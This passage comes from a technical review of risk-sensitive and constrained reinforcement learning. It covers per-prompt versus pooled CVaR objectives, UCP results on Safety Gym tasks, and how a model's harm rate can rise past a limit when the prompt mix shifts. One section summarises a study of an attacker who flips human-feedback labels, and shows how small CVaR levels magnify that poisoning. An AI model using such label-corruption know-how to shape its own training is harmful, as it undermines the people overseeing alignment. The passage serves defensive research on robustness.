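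maximise over π the average over prompts x of CVaR_α(G(x,Y)),

where Y is the model's response to x and G is its score. It takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts.

That choice changes what the model learns. Suppose half of all prompts are hard, and every response to them scores 2. For the other half, 90% of responses score 10 and 10% score 6. At α = 10%, the per-prompt objective is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. CVaR over all responses together is 2, because the worst 10% all come from hard prompts. The per-prompt objective rewards the model for avoiding occasional poor answers to easy questions, while a single CVaR over everything gives those answers no weight and rewards only better answers to hard questions. Someone worried about rare bad answers to any given question would choose the per-prompt objective, while someone worried about the users who get the worst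 service would choose the single CVaR.

CVaR also makes training more sensitive to bad labels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* studies an attacker who flips up to C comparison labels over K episodes. Leaving out factors that do not involve α, the bound on regret is

√(K/α) + C/α.

Moving from α = 100% to α = 5% multiplies the ordinary learning error by 4.5 and the damage from flipped labels by 20. The damage from flipped labels exceeds the learning error once the number of flipped labels, C, exceeds √(αK), where K is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, that threshold is 100 flipped labels at α = 100% and only about 22 at α = 5%. The proposed method gives less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is most uncertain, because false labels do the most damage there. It reduced regret under four kinds of attack. The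 theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the transitions are known or fit in a table, so it does not apply directly to language models.

### Where training still fails

When rewards are sparse and hazards dense, an agent runs into hazards long before it learns to reach its goal, so the multiplier rises early and the agent may never learn the task. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 5, the plain version of UCP had a return of 26.8 and a cost of 4.2. With a limit of 0, it did worse on both measures, with a return of −0.6 and a cost of 8.2. Full UCP had a return of 20.6 and a cost of 1.9 with the same limit of 0, probably because it also trained with looser limits and so learned to reach the goals. Even full UCP earned little on some tasks. With a limit of 0, its return was 26.2 on CarGoal1, but only 3.5 on the more crowded CarGoal2 and −0.1 on CarButton2.

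When α is very small, even massively parallel simulation produces too few of the worst runs to learn from, since 2,048 robots give about two runs in the worst 0.1%. The same problem arises with language models. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain a harmful one, and the other groups provide no information about the harm. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* makes this point about ordinary RLHF, which samples directly from the model. It adds that training on a fixed set of preferences may not teach a model to avoid bad outputs missing from the data. The paper's learned sampler for low-reward text can help, but only with failures the reward model scores as bad.

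Adding constraints can make a problem harder to learn even when they forbid nothing new. On CarGoal2, a total budget of 0 and three separate budgets of 0 forbid the same episodes, but UCP had a return of 3.5 and a cost of 3.1 with the total budget, and a return of −0.3 and a cost of 4.3 with the three budgets. A likely reason is that UCP rarely trains with all three budgets at 0. It draws each budget from 31 values, so a total budget of 0 comes up about 100 times in a run of about 3,000 episodes, while three budgets of 0 come up together in only one episode out of 29,791 on average. For humanoids, Huang and colleagues warn that combining an energy limit with other constraints, such as a ban on self-collisions, can restrict the search for a gait too much.

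A policy that meets a limit in training can also exceed it when conditions change. Zeng and Dixit's robot adapts by switching policies, but the selection rule assumes that each policy's returns come from a fixed distribution. If the terrain keeps changing, results from old trials become misleading, and the robot risks falling in each new one. A language model can exceed its limit just because the mix of prompts changes. In the earlier example, 5% of responses scored 10 for harm and the rest scored −1. If users' questions change and the harmful share rises to 10%, the same model's average score rises from −0.45 to 0.1, which is above the limit of 0.
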